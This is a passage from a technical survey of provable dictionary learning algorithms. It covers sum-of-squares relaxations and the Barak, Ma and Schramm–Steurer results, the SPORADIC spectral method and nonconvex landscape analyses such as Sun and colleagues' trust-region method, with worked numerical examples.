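Ẽ[1] = 1 and Ẽ[q(u)²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial q of degree at most ℓ/2.

More linear equations enforce ‖u‖² = 1. The moments of every actual distribution over unit vectors satisfy these conditions, but so do some lists of numbers that are not the moments of any distribution. A pseudo-distribution is a hypothetical distribution with the given moments, which may not exist. An algorithm cannot sample from it but has access to its low-order averages.

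The moments form a matrix M whose rows and columns correspond to monomials of degree at most ℓ/2. The condition on squares holds exactly when M is positive semidefinite, meaning that qᵀMq ≥ 0 for every vector q. Maximizing a linear function over such matrices, subject to linear constraints, is a semidefinite program, a generalization of a linear program. Algorithms can solve it to high accuracy in time n^(O(ℓ)).

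A low-degree relaxation can allow false solutions. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ each equal 1 or −1, at least two of them must agree, so x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ is at least −1. Degree 2 still allows Ẽ[xᵢxⱼ] = −1/2 for all three pairs, which gives −3/2, because the matrix with ones on its diagonal and −1/2 elsewhere is positive semidefinite. Degree 4 rules this out because it requires the square of 1 + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ to have a nonnegative pseudo-expectation. Since xᵢ² = 1, that square equals four times the expression itself, so its pseudo-expectation would be −2. A higher degree excludes more false solutions but requires a larger program.

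As this example shows, an inequality also holds for pseudo-distributions if the difference between its two sides is a sum of squares of sufficiently low degree. Barak and colleagues therefore rewrote their whole argument in such inequalities. The difficult step was the bound on high moments from the previous subsection, which uses the largest of the overlaps ⟨aᵢ, u⟩². A maximum is not a polynomial, so they replaced it with a sum of high powers. With m atoms, the powers must be of order log m for the sum to approximate the maximum well. This raises ℓ to order log m and the running time to a quasipolynomial n^(O(log n)).

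### From a pseudo-distribution to an atom

Suppose the program returned an actual distribution, uniform over the atoms and their negatives. The average of uuᵀ would then be a mixture of all the atoms. To isolate one, the algorithm draws random Gaussian vectors g₁, …, gₜ, with t of order log n, and computes the top eigenvector of

Ẽ[⟨g₁, u⟩² ⋯ ⟨gₜ, u⟩² uuᵀ].

The product gives each atom a different weight. With probability at least 1/poly(m), one atom's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others, and the top eigenvector is close to that atom. The algorithm repeats this step until P is large at the resulting vector. To find more atoms, it adds the constraint ⟨s, u⟩² ≤ 1 − γ for every vector s already found, where γ is a small constant, and solves the program again. It stops when no pseudo-distribution satisfies all the constraints.

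If τ = n^(−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, the algorithm can replace the Gaussian vectors with fresh samples. When several of these samples all use atom i, each factor ⟨y, u⟩² multiplies the weight of atom i relative to any other atom by about 1/τ on average. About log m/log(1/τ) factors are therefore enough, and this number stays constant as n grows. With m = 65,536 and τ = 1/256, three samples reduce the relative weight of any other atom to 6 × 10⁻⁸, well below 1/m. A constant number of samples share a given atom with probability one over a polynomial, so the algorithm can keep drawing new ones. The degree ℓ can then also be constant, which makes the running time polynomial.

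### What the theorem guarantees

For every fixed accuracy ε, bound on ‖A‖ and δ > 0, the algorithm runs in polynomial time when τ ≤ n^(−δ). With m proportional to n, this allows k up to order n^(1−δ), for example n^0.99. If τ is a sufficiently small constant, so a sample may use a constant fraction of the atoms, the algorithm runs in quasipolynomial time. In both cases the dictionary need only have bounded ‖A‖, which limits m to a constant times n but allows two atoms to be nearly parallel.

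The theorem allows nearly parallel atoms, so it uses a weaker notion of recovery than column-wise error. It guarantees that every atom aᵢ has an output vector b with ⟨aᵢ, b⟩² ≥ 1 − ε, and that every output vector is this close to some atom. One output vector can therefore represent two nearly parallel atoms. Exact recovery is impossible under these assumptions because the coefficients need only be approximately sparse.

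Accuracy is expensive because ε appears in the exponent. The degree d is of order (log ‖A‖)/ε, the algorithm needs n^(O(d)) samples, and the running time is

n^((1/ε)^(O(1)) (d + log m/log(1/τ))).

By contrast, the refinement procedures in earlier sections need only about log(1/ε) additional rounds. For the random dictionary with n = 4,096 and m = 65,536, a column-wise error of 0.32 required d = 64, and a tensor of that order has about 10²³¹ entries. At this size, Arora and colleagues' 2015 update rule needs a warm start with an error of 0.12 if the constant is one. Reducing the error to that level raises d to 446.

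Barak and colleagues suggest passing the output to a local method when the data satisfy stronger conditions. Ruetz and Schnass's theorem is a natural candidate because it allows k of order n/log m. But the theorem requires a starting error of order 1/log m, so ε would have to shrink as 1/(log m)², and the first stage would again take quasipolynomial time.

### Polynomial time at constant sparsity

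Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016), in *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*, removed the logarithm from the exponent of the running time for constant τ. They kept the same reduction and class of nice distributions but extracted atoms from the pseudo-distribution differently.

Their method builds on Jennrich's algorithm, a classical way to decompose a tensor with perpendicular atoms. It takes a random vector g and forms the matrix

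M = Σ ⟨g, aᵢ⟩ aᵢaᵢᵀ.

The atoms are the eigenvectors of M, with eigenvalues ⟨g, aᵢ⟩. For example, with atoms (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) and g = (1, 0), the eigenvalues are 0.6 and −0.8. Without the random weights, the matrix would be the identity, and every direction would be an eigenvector. Jennrich's algorithm needs only a slight difference between the eigenvalues, whereas Barak and colleagues had to concentrate nearly all the weight on one atom. That concentration seems to require moments of logarithmic degree.

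For a pseudo-distribution, the corresponding matrix is Ẽ[⟨g, u⟩uuᵀ], but a small shared error can dominate it. Suppose the solution is uniform over the vectors aᵢ + 0.1w, where w is a fixed unit vector. Each vector is close to an atom. But as the number of atoms m grows, each atom's contribution to the matrix shrinks like 1/m while the contribution of w does not shrink, so in high dimensions the top eigenvector points along w.

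Ma and colleagues exclude such solutions by adding a constraint to the semidefinite program. For m perpendicular atoms, the largest eigenvalue of Ẽ[uuᵀ] must be at most 1/m. With 4,096 atoms this limit is 0.00024, whereas the shared error gives an average of about 0.01 along w. The constraint substitutes for maximizing entropy because it forces the solution to spread evenly over the atoms. Such spreading is unusual in a relaxation of a search problem, where the intended solution is normally a single point with no entropy.

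For overcomplete dictionaries, the limit becomes ‖A‖²/m, adjusted as the algorithm finds atoms. Ma and colleagues also replace ⟨g, u⟩ with a product of s random quadratic functions of u, where s is of order (1/ε) log(‖A‖/ε). Unlike the number of factors in the 2014 algorithm, s does not depend on m, so the running time is polynomial for fixed ε and ‖A‖. Their dictionary theorem states a running time of n^(O(d)), with d of order (log ‖A‖)/ε, but the detailed algorithm tries n^(O(s³)) random choices for each atom, which suggests a larger exponent. The theorem also requires τ ≤ d^(−O(d)), so the sparsity it allows is constant but extremely small.

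Ma and colleagues have a cheaper way to increase accuracy, but it applies only when the atoms are nearly perpendicular. For overcomplete dictionaries with coherence at most ρ < 1, another of their theorems lets d grow like log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε:

d of order (1 + log ‖A‖²)/log(1/ρ) × log(1/ε).

For the random dictionary, with ρ about 0.104 and ε = 0.1, this expression is about 4, while (log ‖A‖²)/ε is 32. Incoherence therefore helps, although the method does not require it. The mixed moments still limit the final accuracy because the theorem's error bound includes the error in the tensor.

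### Replacing the semidefinite program

Semidefinite programs of this kind are very large, and in 4,096 dimensions even the degree-4 moment matrix has about 8.4 million rows. *Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs*, a 2015 paper on tensors with random components, introduced a way to avoid solving them. The method builds a matrix directly from the data, using the sum-of-squares analysis as a guide, and extracts the answer from the matrix's eigenvectors.

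Schramm and Steurer (2017), in *Fast and robust tensor decomposition with applications to dictionary learning*, applied the idea to dictionaries with orthogonal atoms. They use only fourth moments and assume the coefficients are nice at d = 4. They still allow correlated supports, and τ may be a small constant.

Jennrich's algorithm alone cannot handle the mixed moments. An error that is small when the fourth-moment tensor forms an n² × n² matrix can be √n times as large when the same entries form an n³ × n matrix, and the second size determines how much the error disturbs the random combination. At n = 4,096 the difference is a factor of 64. Schramm and Steurer therefore clean the tensor first:

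1. Arrange the fourth moments as an n² × n² matrix, subtract a small constant from every eigenvalue and set negative ones to zero. This removes error spread thinly over many directions.
2. Rearrange the tensor's indices and repeat. Some mixed terms line up into a few large eigenvalues in the first arrangement, but are small in the second.
3. Arrange the result as an n³ × n matrix and cap its singular values at 1, then do the same for a second arrangement.
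4. Apply Jennrich's algorithm.

The method recovers 99% of the atoms, each with ⟨aᵢ, b⟩² ≥ 1 − O(τ), which is a column-wise error of order √τ. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about m³ samples and m³n⁴ time. Schramm and Steurer suspect that about m² samples are enough. If the atoms are linearly independent but not perpendicular, the learner can first estimate a linear transformation that makes them perpendicular, with overhead polynomial in the condition number of A. The method fails for overcomplete dictionaries because no linear transformation can make more than n atoms perpendicular in n dimensions.

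| Result | Dictionary | Sparsity | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues | bounded ‖A‖ | τ ≤ n^(−δ) | polynomial | any fixed ε |
| Barak and colleagues | bounded ‖A‖ | small constant τ | quasipolynomial | any fixed ε |
| Ma and colleagues | bounded ‖A‖ | small constant τ | polynomial | any fixed ε |
| Schramm and Steurer | perpendicular atoms | small constant τ | m³n⁴ | error √τ, for 99% of atoms |

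For a square dictionary with n = 4,096, Schramm and Steurer's method would need about 7 × 10¹⁰ samples and 2 × 10²⁵ operations. None of the three papers reports running its algorithm on data, and Schramm and Steurer describe the sum-of-squares algorithms as "far from practical".

Hopkins, Schramm and Shi (2022), in *A Robust Spectral Algorithm for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition*, extended the spectral approach to fourth-order tensors with up to about n² components, assuming almost no structure in the components. If the error in the tensor is at most of order 1/log n, the running time is about m²n³, where m is the number of components. At n = 4,096 and m = 65,536 that is 3 × 10²⁰ operations, while they put the corresponding sum-of-squares method at mn²⁴ or more, which is over 10⁹¹. With a small constant error, the algorithm still recovers 99% of the components, but less accurately and with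 a slightly larger exponent on m in the running time. Their simulations tested only how well-conditioned random tensors are. They describe the algorithm as a step towards practical dictionary learning, but do not prove a theorem about it.

*Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models* (2024) gives an efficient method for approximating high-order moments and uses it to learn mixtures of Gaussians and sums of ReLUs, although dictionary learning is not among the applications it lists. For dictionaries, the main remaining weakness of the sum-of-squares guarantees is accuracy. Novikov and White point out that these methods need superpolynomial time to reach an error that shrinks as the dimension grows, while their own spectral method does so in polynomial time for RIP dictionaries.

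## A spectral algorithm at nearly linear sparsity

Novikov and White's spectral method, SPORADIC (Spectral Oracle Dictionary Learning), provably recovers RIP dictionaries to any accuracy in polynomial time, with sparsity k up to n/log^(6+η) n for any η > 0. It needs no warm start and works with n × n matrices.

SPORADIC returns to the inner products between samples used in clustering. According to Novikov and White, researchers had stopped using them on dense codes, where it is hard to tell which atom two samples share. SPORADIC avoids this problem by first estimating the span of all k atoms in each sample, then comparing the spans of different samples to separate the atoms.

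### Weighting samples by correlation

The algorithm picks one sample y₀, with support S₀, and computes

M = (1/p) Σ ⟨y₀, y⟩² yyᵀ, summed over the other samples.

This is the matrix from the 2015 initializer of Arora and colleagues, with both reference samples set to y₀. The 2015 initializer needs two samples that share exactly one atom, and such pairs become rare once k is well above √m.

Suppose the nonzero coefficients are ±1 and the dictionary is random. Then ⟨y₀, y⟩² averages k²/n if y and y₀ share no atom, and k²/n + 1 if they share one. Once k passes √n, this difference is too small to tell whether a single pair shares an atom. But the interference that produces the k²/n term doesn't depend on which atoms y contains, so on average it raises the variance of M equally in all directions, while a shared atom raises it only along that atom. Averaging over more samples makes this small excess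 measurable.

Novikov and White calculated the expected value of M. Apart from an overall factor of k/m and small errors, it is

Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ (over i in S₀) + (k/m) vvᵀ + c AAᵀ, where v = AAᵀy₀.

The first term contains the atoms of y₀. The second is a spike along v, which is nearly parallel to y₀ and so lies close to the span of those atoms. The third is the background, where c is about k²/n for a heavily overcomplete random dictionary. The learner can remove the background because the ordinary covariance of the samples is (k/m)AAᵀ. SPORADIC subtracts the multiple of this covariance that leaves the remainder with the smallest sum of squared entries. The k leading eigenvectors of this remainder approximately span the atoms of y₀.

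For a random dictionary with n = 4,096 and m = 65,536, the numbers are:

| k | Average weight with one shared atom, relative to none | Extra variance along a shared atom, relative to background | Samples, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.0 | 6% | 1 million |
| 200 | 1.1 | 0.6% | 100 million |
| 400 | 1.03 | 0.2% | 1.6 billion |

The last column follows from the one before it. The background is k²m/n² times as strong as the signal, and a covariance estimate from p samples has a relative error of about √(n/p). The error in estimating the background therefore falls below the signal once p exceeds n(k²m/n²)² = m²k⁴/n³. If m is close to n, this is about n samples when k = √n and about n³ when k is nearly n.

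The subtraction step adds a second requirement, that p be of order k¹⁰/n⁶. This exceeds the first requirement when k is above n^(5/6) and approaches n⁴ at the densest level. The proof has to control the error summed over all n² entries of the covariance matrix, which takes about n times as many samples as controlling the error in any one direction. Novikov and White suspect that a better way of subtracting the background would reduce the total to about n³.

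### Intersecting the subspaces

In three dimensions, suppose one sample uses the atoms (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another uses (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each sample's atoms span a plane, and the two planes meet in the line spanned by the shared atom, (0, 1, 0). The same holds in n dimensions because the RIP keeps the spans of disjoint supports well apart.

Two estimated subspaces almost never intersect exactly, so SPORADIC looks for directions that nearly belong to both. If the columns of F₁ and F₂ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of (I − F₂F₂ᵀ)F₁ measure how far directions in the first subspace lie from the second. A nearly shared direction gives a singular value near zero, and the algorithm accepts it as an atom only if exactly one singular value is below 1/2.

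Two supports share k²/m atoms on average, so denser samples require intersecting more than two subspaces. For ℓ supports the average is k^ℓ/m^(ℓ−1), and Novikov and White choose the smallest ℓ that makes it less than 1/2. They state that order m log m separate groups of ℓ samples are then enough to isolate every atom, but this overlooks the effect of rounding ℓ up to a whole number. With m = 65,536 and k = 200, the rule gives ℓ = 3. All three samples use a given atom in only about one of every 35 million groups, but the theorem can require as few as 6 million groups. Pairs would work better here, since about a third of them share exactly one atom. In general the stated number of groups can be too small by a factor of up to m/k, so correcting it leaves the running time polynomial.

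### From rough atoms to exact supports

At the densest level, the error of these first estimates shrinks only like a power of 1/log n, but that is enough to find the supports. To decide whether a sample uses atom i, SPORADIC projects the estimated atom onto the sample's estimated subspace. The projection has length near 1 if the sample uses the atom and near 0 otherwise. If the estimated atom and subspace are each within 1/8 of their true values, a threshold of 1/2 classifies every sample correctly.

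The algorithm then computes the covariance of all the samples that use atom i and subtracts the background as before. What remains is close to aᵢaᵢᵀ, so its leading eigenvector is a much better estimate of the atom. This second estimate must be accurate enough to reveal the signs of the coefficients. A sample has length about √k, so an error of e in the atom can change its inner product with the sample by about e√k, and the theorem requires an error of at most 3/(8√k), or 0.027 at k = 200.

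Once the signs are known, SPORADIC flips samples as needed to make their coefficients on atom i positive, then averages them. The contributions of the other atoms mostly cancel, leaving an error of about √(m/p), the same as if an oracle had supplied the supports and signs. If the coefficients are exactly ±1, the supports and signs determine X, so the algorithm can solve for the dictionary exactly.

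Finding a subspace for every sample takes about p²n² operations, or around 10²³ for the k = 200 row of the table. The subspaces can be computed in parallel.

### The conditions and their cost

The theorem requires the following, with unspecified constants:

- A is a nearly tight frame, meaning that its atoms cover all directions about equally. Formally, AAᵀ differs from (m/n)I by at most order √(m/n).
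- Its coherence is at most order log n/√n.
- Its RIP constant δ₂ₖ is below 1/8 and at most order √k log n/√n.
- Supports are uniformly random sets of k atoms.
- The nonzero coefficients are independent and symmetric around zero, with magnitudes between two positive constants.

Random dictionaries satisfy the first three with high probability. The proof treats coefficients of ±1, and Novikov and White expect it to extend to Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients with few changes.

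The dictionary must also be more than slightly overcomplete. The error bound contains the term √(n/m) log n, so m must exceed n log² n by a large enough factor. This term comes from the spike along v, which is parallel to y₀ in an exactly tight frame but tilts away by roughly √(n/m) in a random dictionary. A second term, mk log⁴ n/n², limits the product mk. Together, the two terms limit k to about n/log⁶ n.

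Because of those logarithms, SPORADIC improves on clustering only asymptotically, and its theorem covers no dictionary of practical size. Even if every constant were one, n/log⁶ n would stay below 1 until n reached about 24 million, and it would not pass √n until n was about 10²⁰. The theorem also does not cover sparser data, because its bound on the failure probability includes the term 2p² exp(−k²/m), which exceeds one unless k² is well above m. Novikov and White suggest that about n samples are enough near k = √n, but their theorem does not prove it.

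Uniform supports matter because the method relies on averages over all samples. Suppose half of the samples that use atom b also use atom a. If y₀ uses a but not b, samples that use b get extra weight because half of them also use a, and M has a peak along b about half as high as the peaks along the atoms of y₀. Novikov and White leave more general supports to future work.

### Simulations

The experiments used far smaller problems than the theorem covers, with m = 2n. In the first, Novikov and White looked for the largest k at which the recovered atoms had an average inner product above 0.95 with the true ones and the intersection step made mistakes in fewer than 8% of cases. They let p grow like n², n³ or n⁴, scaled to equal 30,000 at n = 500. The largest k grew linearly with n when p grew like n⁴, and more slowly otherwise, as the theory predicts. But 30,000 samples is about half a millionth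 of n⁴ at this size, so the constants are much smaller than the proof implies. The test was also easier than full recovery because it used the first 50 samples, whose supports they arranged so that consecutive pairs shared an atom.

The second experiment had n = 300, m = 600 and between 10,000 and 22,000 samples. With enough data, the final average was as accurate as one computed from the true supports and signs. Surprisingly, the estimates from the middle stage were slightly more accurate than both averages at every sample size. Novikov and White could not tell whether the final stage is unnecessary or helps only with more data. They measured errors only on atoms that the algorithm had correctly found.

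### Individually recoverable features

In 2014, Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues had reached n/polylog(n) nonzeros, but in quasipolynomial time and for a different kind of dictionary. They think of the coordinates of y as pixels and the atoms as image features. A feature is individually recoverable if its presence changes the pixels it affects in a way that other likely combinations of features could not reproduce. Someone who knew the dictionary could then detect the feature from those pixels alone.

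This definition is hard to use in a proof, so the theorem relies on stronger conditions. Once every pixel is rescaled to have variance one, each atom must have at least order log² n large entries, and any two atoms may share only a small fraction of their large entries. The small entries must contribute little to the variance. Each coefficient is independently 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, with θ below order 1/log^2.5 n, so the theorem does not require random signs.

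The algorithm searches for a signature set, a group of about log² n pixels that one feature affects strongly and every other feature affects only weakly. Suppose a feature adds 1 to each of 69 pixels that otherwise fluctuate independently with standard deviation 1. The feature raises their sum by 69, about eight times the sum's standard deviation of 8.3, so the sum reveals the feature reliably even though no single pixel does.

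These sets are not known in advance, so the algorithm tries every set of the right size, which for n = 4,096 means about 10¹⁵¹ sets of 69 pixels. Some sets are misleading because two features affect them strongly. To exclude these, the algorithm averages the samples in which the sum is unusually high, takes the largest entries of the average as a bigger set of pixels, and tests that set instead. Two features share few large entries, so they cannot both dominate the bigger set that gives the strongest response. A final refinement reduces the error to any fixed power of 1/n with polynomially many samples, but the search takes time n^(O(log² n)).

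Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues considered dense RIP matrices a poor match for real data, where a feature usually affects few pixels. Their conditions exclude a dense random dictionary because its rescaled entries are only about 1/√k. SPORADIC's conditions, however, exclude many sparse dictionaries. If each atom has d equal nonzero entries, two atoms that share one nonzero position have an inner product of magnitude 1/d, which is too large for SPORADIC when d is well below √n/log n.

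### An intermediate result with fewer assumptions on supports

*Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, 2018) had also given a polynomial-time algorithm that works at sparsity above √n. The algorithm computes weighted averages of the samples to get candidate atoms, then tests each candidate. With random supports, it allows sparsity k up to about n^(2/3) for incoherent RIP dictionaries, ignoring logarithmic factors and powers of m/n.

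The test uses a histogram of the candidate's inner products with the samples. When the coefficients are ±1, the values for a true atom cluster around −1, 0 and 1 because the interference is typically only about √(k/n). A vector far from every atom does not produce this pattern. The test works for k up to n/polylog(m), so the harder part is producing good candidates.

It also tolerates very irregular supports. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan studied data where an adversary chooses most of the supports and only a small fraction are random. The adversary's samples can dominate any average over all the samples, but the full algorithm still succeeds for k up to about √n. They also showed that if every three atoms appear together in at least a few samples, polynomially many samples determine the dictionary even at nearly linear sparsity. Their proof relies on testing a fine grid of directions, which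 can take exponential time. They gave a counterexample showing that it is not enough for every pair of atoms to appear together.

| Result | Dictionary | Largest k | Supports | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues | atoms with few large entries in common | order m/log^2.5 n | independent atoms | n^(O(log² n)) |
| Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan | incoherent and RIP | about n^(2/3) | uniformly random | polynomial |
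| Novikov and White | nearly tight frame and RIP | n/log^(6+η) n | uniformly random | polynomial |

### Work since SPORADIC

There appears to be no newer polynomial-time theorem for overcomplete dictionaries at this density. Novikov also co-authored *Imaging with super-resolution in changing random media* (Christie, Leibovich and colleagues, 2025), in which each atom describes how waves from one source reach an array of receivers. The paper calls SPORADIC a significant improvement but notes that methods for general dictionaries still have no guarantee without a good starting point. It instead uses the greedy version of MOD with restarts and clustering, and with 50% more columns than the expected number of atoms. The extra columns end up as mixtures of true atoms. Clustering removes these mixtures because only the true atoms recur from run to run.

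*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also uses the spans of supports, but to prove that a learned dictionary recovers the true atoms under certain conditions. The proof assumes that the learned dictionary reconstructs the data accurately with sparse, nonnegative codes, and that both dictionaries satisfy a lower RIP bound. It shows that the span of each true support must then match the span of a learned support, and uses these matches to identify the atoms. It does not give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding such a dictionary.

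## Nonconvex objectives without bad local minima

A simple way to look for an atom is to pick a random direction and improve it step by step until no small change helps. This search can stop at a spurious local minimum, a point that is better than all its neighbours but is not a solution. The algorithms in earlier sections avoid this by starting close to the answer or by not searching locally. But for some objectives every local minimum is a solution, so the search can start anywhere. Sun and colleagues proved this in 2015 for complete dictionaries, and later work extended part of the result to overcomplete ones.

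### Replacing the linear constraint with a sphere

ER-SpUD looks for the sparse rows of X in the row space of Y. It minimizes an ℓ1 norm under a linear constraint, which limits k to about √n. Sun and colleagues kept the ℓ1 norm, apart from some smoothing, but required the vector to have length one:

minimize the average of h(qᵀy) over the samples y, subject to ‖q‖ = 1.

Here h(z) = ν log cosh(z/ν) is a smooth approximation to |z| that rounds off the kink at zero over a width of about ν. The unit sphere is not convex, so the problem is no longer a linear program.

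In two dimensions, let the atoms be e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), so that each sample y equals its code x, and let the coefficients be Bernoulli-Gaussian. This calculation ignores the smoothing and measures the objective in units of √(2/π), the average magnitude of a standard normal variable. At q = e₁ the objective is the average of |x₁|, which is θ. At q = (1, 1)/√2 it is the average of |x₁ + x₂|/√2. Both coefficients are nonzero with probability θ², in which case (x₁ + x₂)/√2 is standard normal and the average is 1. Exactly one is nonzero with probability 2θ(1 − θ), in which case the average is 1/√2. The objective at this point is therefore θ² + √2 θ(1 − θ).

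| θ | Objective at e₁ | Objective at (1, 1)/√2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.137 | 1.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.387 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.604 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.937 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The objective is higher at the diagonal than at the atom for every θ below 1. At θ = 1 the two values are equal because a Gaussian vector has the same distribution in every direction, so no method can find the atoms. At an angle t from e₁, the objective is θ² + θ(1 − θ)(|cos t| + |sin t|), which rises from each atom to the nearest diagonal. The only local minima are therefore e₁, e₂ and their negatives.

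The evenly spread vector that defeats ER-SpUD on denser samples is no longer a problem, because the sphere constraint fixes its length at one. Its objective is then about √θ, in the same units as the table, compared with θ for a single atom. At θ = 0.05, these values are about 0.22 and 0.05.

### Saddle points

In higher dimensions, a local search can also slow down or stop at a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the objective falls in some directions. With three atoms, (1, 1, 0)/√2 is a saddle point where the objective falls towards e₁ and e₂ and rises towards e₃.

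Such points are very common. Bai, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Subgradient Descent Learns Orthogonal Dictionaries*, found every stationary point of the unsmoothed objective for an orthogonal dictionary with unlimited data. Each one combines one or more atoms with weights of equal magnitude and arbitrary signs. There are 3ⁿ − 1 of them, about 3 × 10³⁰ for n = 64, and only the 2n signed atoms are minima.

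An objective is called strict-saddle if every stationary point either is close to a local minimum or has a direction of negative curvature, meaning one in which the objective curves downward by more than a negligible amount. An algorithm that uses curvature as well as slope can then escape saddle points and keep making progress until it is near a local minimum.

Sun and colleagues proved that the smoothed objective has this property for orthogonal dictionaries when θ is below 1/2, ν is at most of order n^(−5/4), and there are enough samples. Around each signed atom, let d be the length of the part of q that is perpendicular to the atom. The proof divides the surroundings into three zones:

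- For d up to ν/(4√2), the objective is bowl-shaped and has a single minimum.
- From there to d = 0.022, it slopes down towards the atom at a rate of at least a constant times θ.
- Further out, it has negative curvature of at least a constant times θ along the line through the atom.

The zones around the 2n signed atoms cover the whole sphere. The objective therefore has exactly 2n local minima, each within about 0.09ν of a signed atom.

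If a complete dictionary A is not orthogonal, the learner first multiplies Y by (YYᵀ/(pθ))^(−1/2), which does not require knowing A. For large p, YYᵀ/(pθ) is close to AAᵀ, so the new data behave as if they came from the orthogonal dictionary (AAᵀ)^(−1/2)A.

### The trust-region algorithm

The companion paper, Sun, Qu and Wright (2015), *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere II*, turns this geometry into an algorithm. At the current q, it approximates the objective by the quadratic function

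f(q) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the slope along the sphere, H is the curvature along the sphere, and δ is a step perpendicular to q. It minimizes this approximation over all steps of length at most Δ, the region where it trusts the approximation, and then follows the great circle from q in the direction of δ. At a saddle point g is zero, but H has a negative eigenvalue, so the best step follows the corresponding eigenvector downhill. Close to a minimum the limit Δ no longer matters, and the error is roughly squared at every step, as in Newton's method.

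Because of the smoothing, the result is only approximately an atom. To make it exact, the algorithm solves ER-SpUD's linear program once, with r set to the approximate answer. ER-SpUD had to take r from the data, so many atoms could have weights close to the largest. Here r has an inner product of at least 0.996 with the correct vector, so one atom has by far the largest weight. Sun and colleagues proved that the program then returns an exact row of X if θ is below 1/3, which is why the full theorem has a stricter limit on θ than the landscape result. To find the next row, the algorithm repeats the search among vectors perpendicular to those it has already found.

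The theorem guarantees exact recovery of A and X in polynomial time, from any starting point, for any complete dictionary and any constant θ below 1/3. A sample can therefore use almost a third of the atoms. With ν of order n^(−5/4) and θ fixed, the guarantee requires about n^5.5 samples for an orthogonal dictionary and about n⁹κ⁸ for a general complete dictionary, where κ is the condition number of A, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. The bound on the number of steps is about n¹³. Sun and colleagues call this bound pessimistic and say they wanted to establish polynomial time, not the best exponent. In their simulations with orthogonal dictionaries, 5n² log n samples were enough to find a row even when k was a constant fraction of n.

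### Image patches

A test on photographs had motivated the theory. Sun and colleagues cut each of three greyscale images into 4,096 patches of 8 × 8 pixels and learned an orthogonal dictionary of 64 atoms for each image. They ran alternating minimization from 100 random starting dictionaries. For each image, the final ℓ1 norms of the codes differed by less than one part in a thousand across the runs.

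The landscape theorem does not cover the algorithm used in this first test, so Sun and colleagues repeated the test with the trust-region method. The 100 runs again agreed to within one part in a thousand. The atoms looked like small oriented edges, similar to the wavelets used in image compression. A full run took about 20 minutes on a laptop. For n = 64, the theorem requires 8.6 billion samples in the orthogonal case, even if the constant in its sample bound is one.

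The agreement in ℓ1 norm across runs suggests that they all reached a global minimum, as the theory predicts if the Bernoulli-Gaussian model fits image patches. It is weaker evidence that they found the right atoms, because different dictionaries can give nearly the same ℓ1 norm and nobody knows a true dictionary for these images. Sun and colleagues describe the success of alternating minimization as still "mysterious", because no theory explains how it avoids stationary points that are not global minima.

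They also plotted the objective for coefficients that violate the model's assumptions. The landscape kept its shape when the coefficients were sparse but correlated, and lost it only when they became dense. With independent coefficients drawn from a uniform distribution, however, the atoms turned from minima into maxima as θ grew. For the unsmoothed objective, a direction that mixes many atoms has a lower value than a single atom once θ exceeds about 0.85. A learner who does not know θ therefore cannot tell whether to minimize or maximize.

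### Simpler algorithms for square dictionaries

Calculating curvature takes a lot of computation, and later work showed that it is unnecessary. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Gradient Descent*, Gilboa, Buchanan and Wright (2018) proved that for orthogonal dictionaries, ordinary gradient descent from a random start gets close to a global minimum in a number of steps that is a low-order polynomial in n. Gradient descent can run into a saddle point only from a thin set of starting positions. Near this set, the objective curves downward away from it, so a path that starts slightly to one side moves further away.

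Bai and colleagues removed the smoothing too. Their algorithm averages sign(qᵀy)y over the samples, takes the part perpendicular to q, moves q a small step in the opposite direction and rescales it to length one. It converges to an atom if the squared inner product of the starting q with that atom is at least 1 + 1/(5 log n) times that with any other atom (about 1.05 times for n = 64). A random start meets this condition for some atom with probability at least one half, and each atom is equally likely, so order n log n random starts find the whole dictionary with high probability. The theorem covers θ from 1/n to 1/2 and requires about n⁴/θ² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. In simulations with n up to 100, order n² samples were enough.

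Both methods find one atom at a time. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Complete Dictionary Learning via $\ell^4$-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group*, search for all of them together by maximizing the sum of the fourth powers of the entries of BᵀY over all orthogonal matrices B. For vectors of fixed length, a large sum of fourth powers means that a few entries dominate, so maximizing it favours sparse codes. Each step replaces B with the orthogonal matrix nearest to

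Y((BᵀY)³)ᵀ,

where the cube applies to each entry separately. Cubing exaggerates the large coefficients, and so pulls each column of B towards the atom it already fits best. In two dimensions, suppose B is rotated by an angle t from the true dictionary. With unlimited data and θ close to zero, one step changes the angle to t′ with tan t′ ≈ tan³ t, so an error of 30° falls to 10.9°, then to 0.41°, then to 0.00002°. Denser codes slow this down, because close to the solution each step multiplies the error by about θ. At θ = 0.1, the same start gives 13.6°, 2.2° and 0.22°.

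Zhai and colleagues proved that, with enough samples, the global maxima are close to the true dictionary for every θ between 0 and 1. But they proved convergence only from starting points near a maximum. In their experiments, the method was faster and more successful than K-SVD and the ℓ1-based methods, although the ℓ1-based methods have a stronger guarantee.

### Finding atoms instead of rows

None of these proofs carries over directly to overcomplete dictionaries, because the row space of Y no longer contains the rows of X. Qu, Zhai and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning* by looking for atoms instead. They maximize the sum of (qᵀy)⁴ over the samples, again with ‖q‖ = 1.

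For Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients, the average of (qᵀy)⁴ is

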